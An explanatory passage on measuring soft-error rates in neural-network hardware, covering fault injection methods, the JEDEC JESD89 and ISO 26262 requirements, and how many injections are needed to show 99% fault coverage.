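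A margin of 1 percentage point is also wide for bits that rarely cause failures, since it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. TreeFI makes the test faster but does not make the faults more realistic. Bires and colleagues injected only single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers, which in YOLOv3 caused a much smaller share of critical errors than neutrons did. They expect the method to work with other number formats but have not tested them.

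### What the standards require

JEDEC's soft-error test standard, JESD89, covers measurements on real chips. Engineers can run many chips under natural radiation until enough errors accumulate, or speed up the test with a particle source. The accelerated version needs a neutron beam and a separate test with alpha particles, because a neutron beam does not reproduce the alpha particles from the chip's own packaging. A FIT rate from a neutron beam alone therefore leaves out part of the natural error rate. The standard does not cover fault injection, so neither an AVF nor an SVF can replace the measured rate.

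The car-safety standard ISO 26262 applies to a car's electronic systems, including any that run neural networks. It has four safety levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. At ASIL D, the usual target is that random hardware failures across the whole system violate a given safety goal, such as preventing unintended braking, at a rate below 10 FIT. At least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware must also come from faults that are harmless on their own or that a safety mechanism, such as ECC, controls.

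To check these targets, engineers need the fault rate, from a beam test or field data, and the share of faults that are harmless or caught, from fault injection. If a chip has 1,000 FIT of upsets and 99% are harmless or caught, the remaining 10 FIT would use up the whole system's allowance.

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for testing safety mechanisms, and its guidance on semiconductors allows engineers to do this in simulation before the chip exists. They have to justify the fault model and the level of detail. RTL injection works well for testing a protective circuit because the model includes that circuit. A microarchitectural model can test the protection only if it includes it, and some do not. GPGPU-Sim, for example, has no ECC. Instruction-level and tensor-level injection cannot test ECC either, because they insert the wrong value after ECC would have corrected it, but they can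 test a software check, such as a filter for impossible numbers.

The 99% target also affects how many injections are needed. If 990 of 1,000 injected faults are harmless or caught, the measured share is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. If 1,990 of 2,000 are harmless or caught, the interval runs from about 99.1% to 99.8%, entirely above the target.
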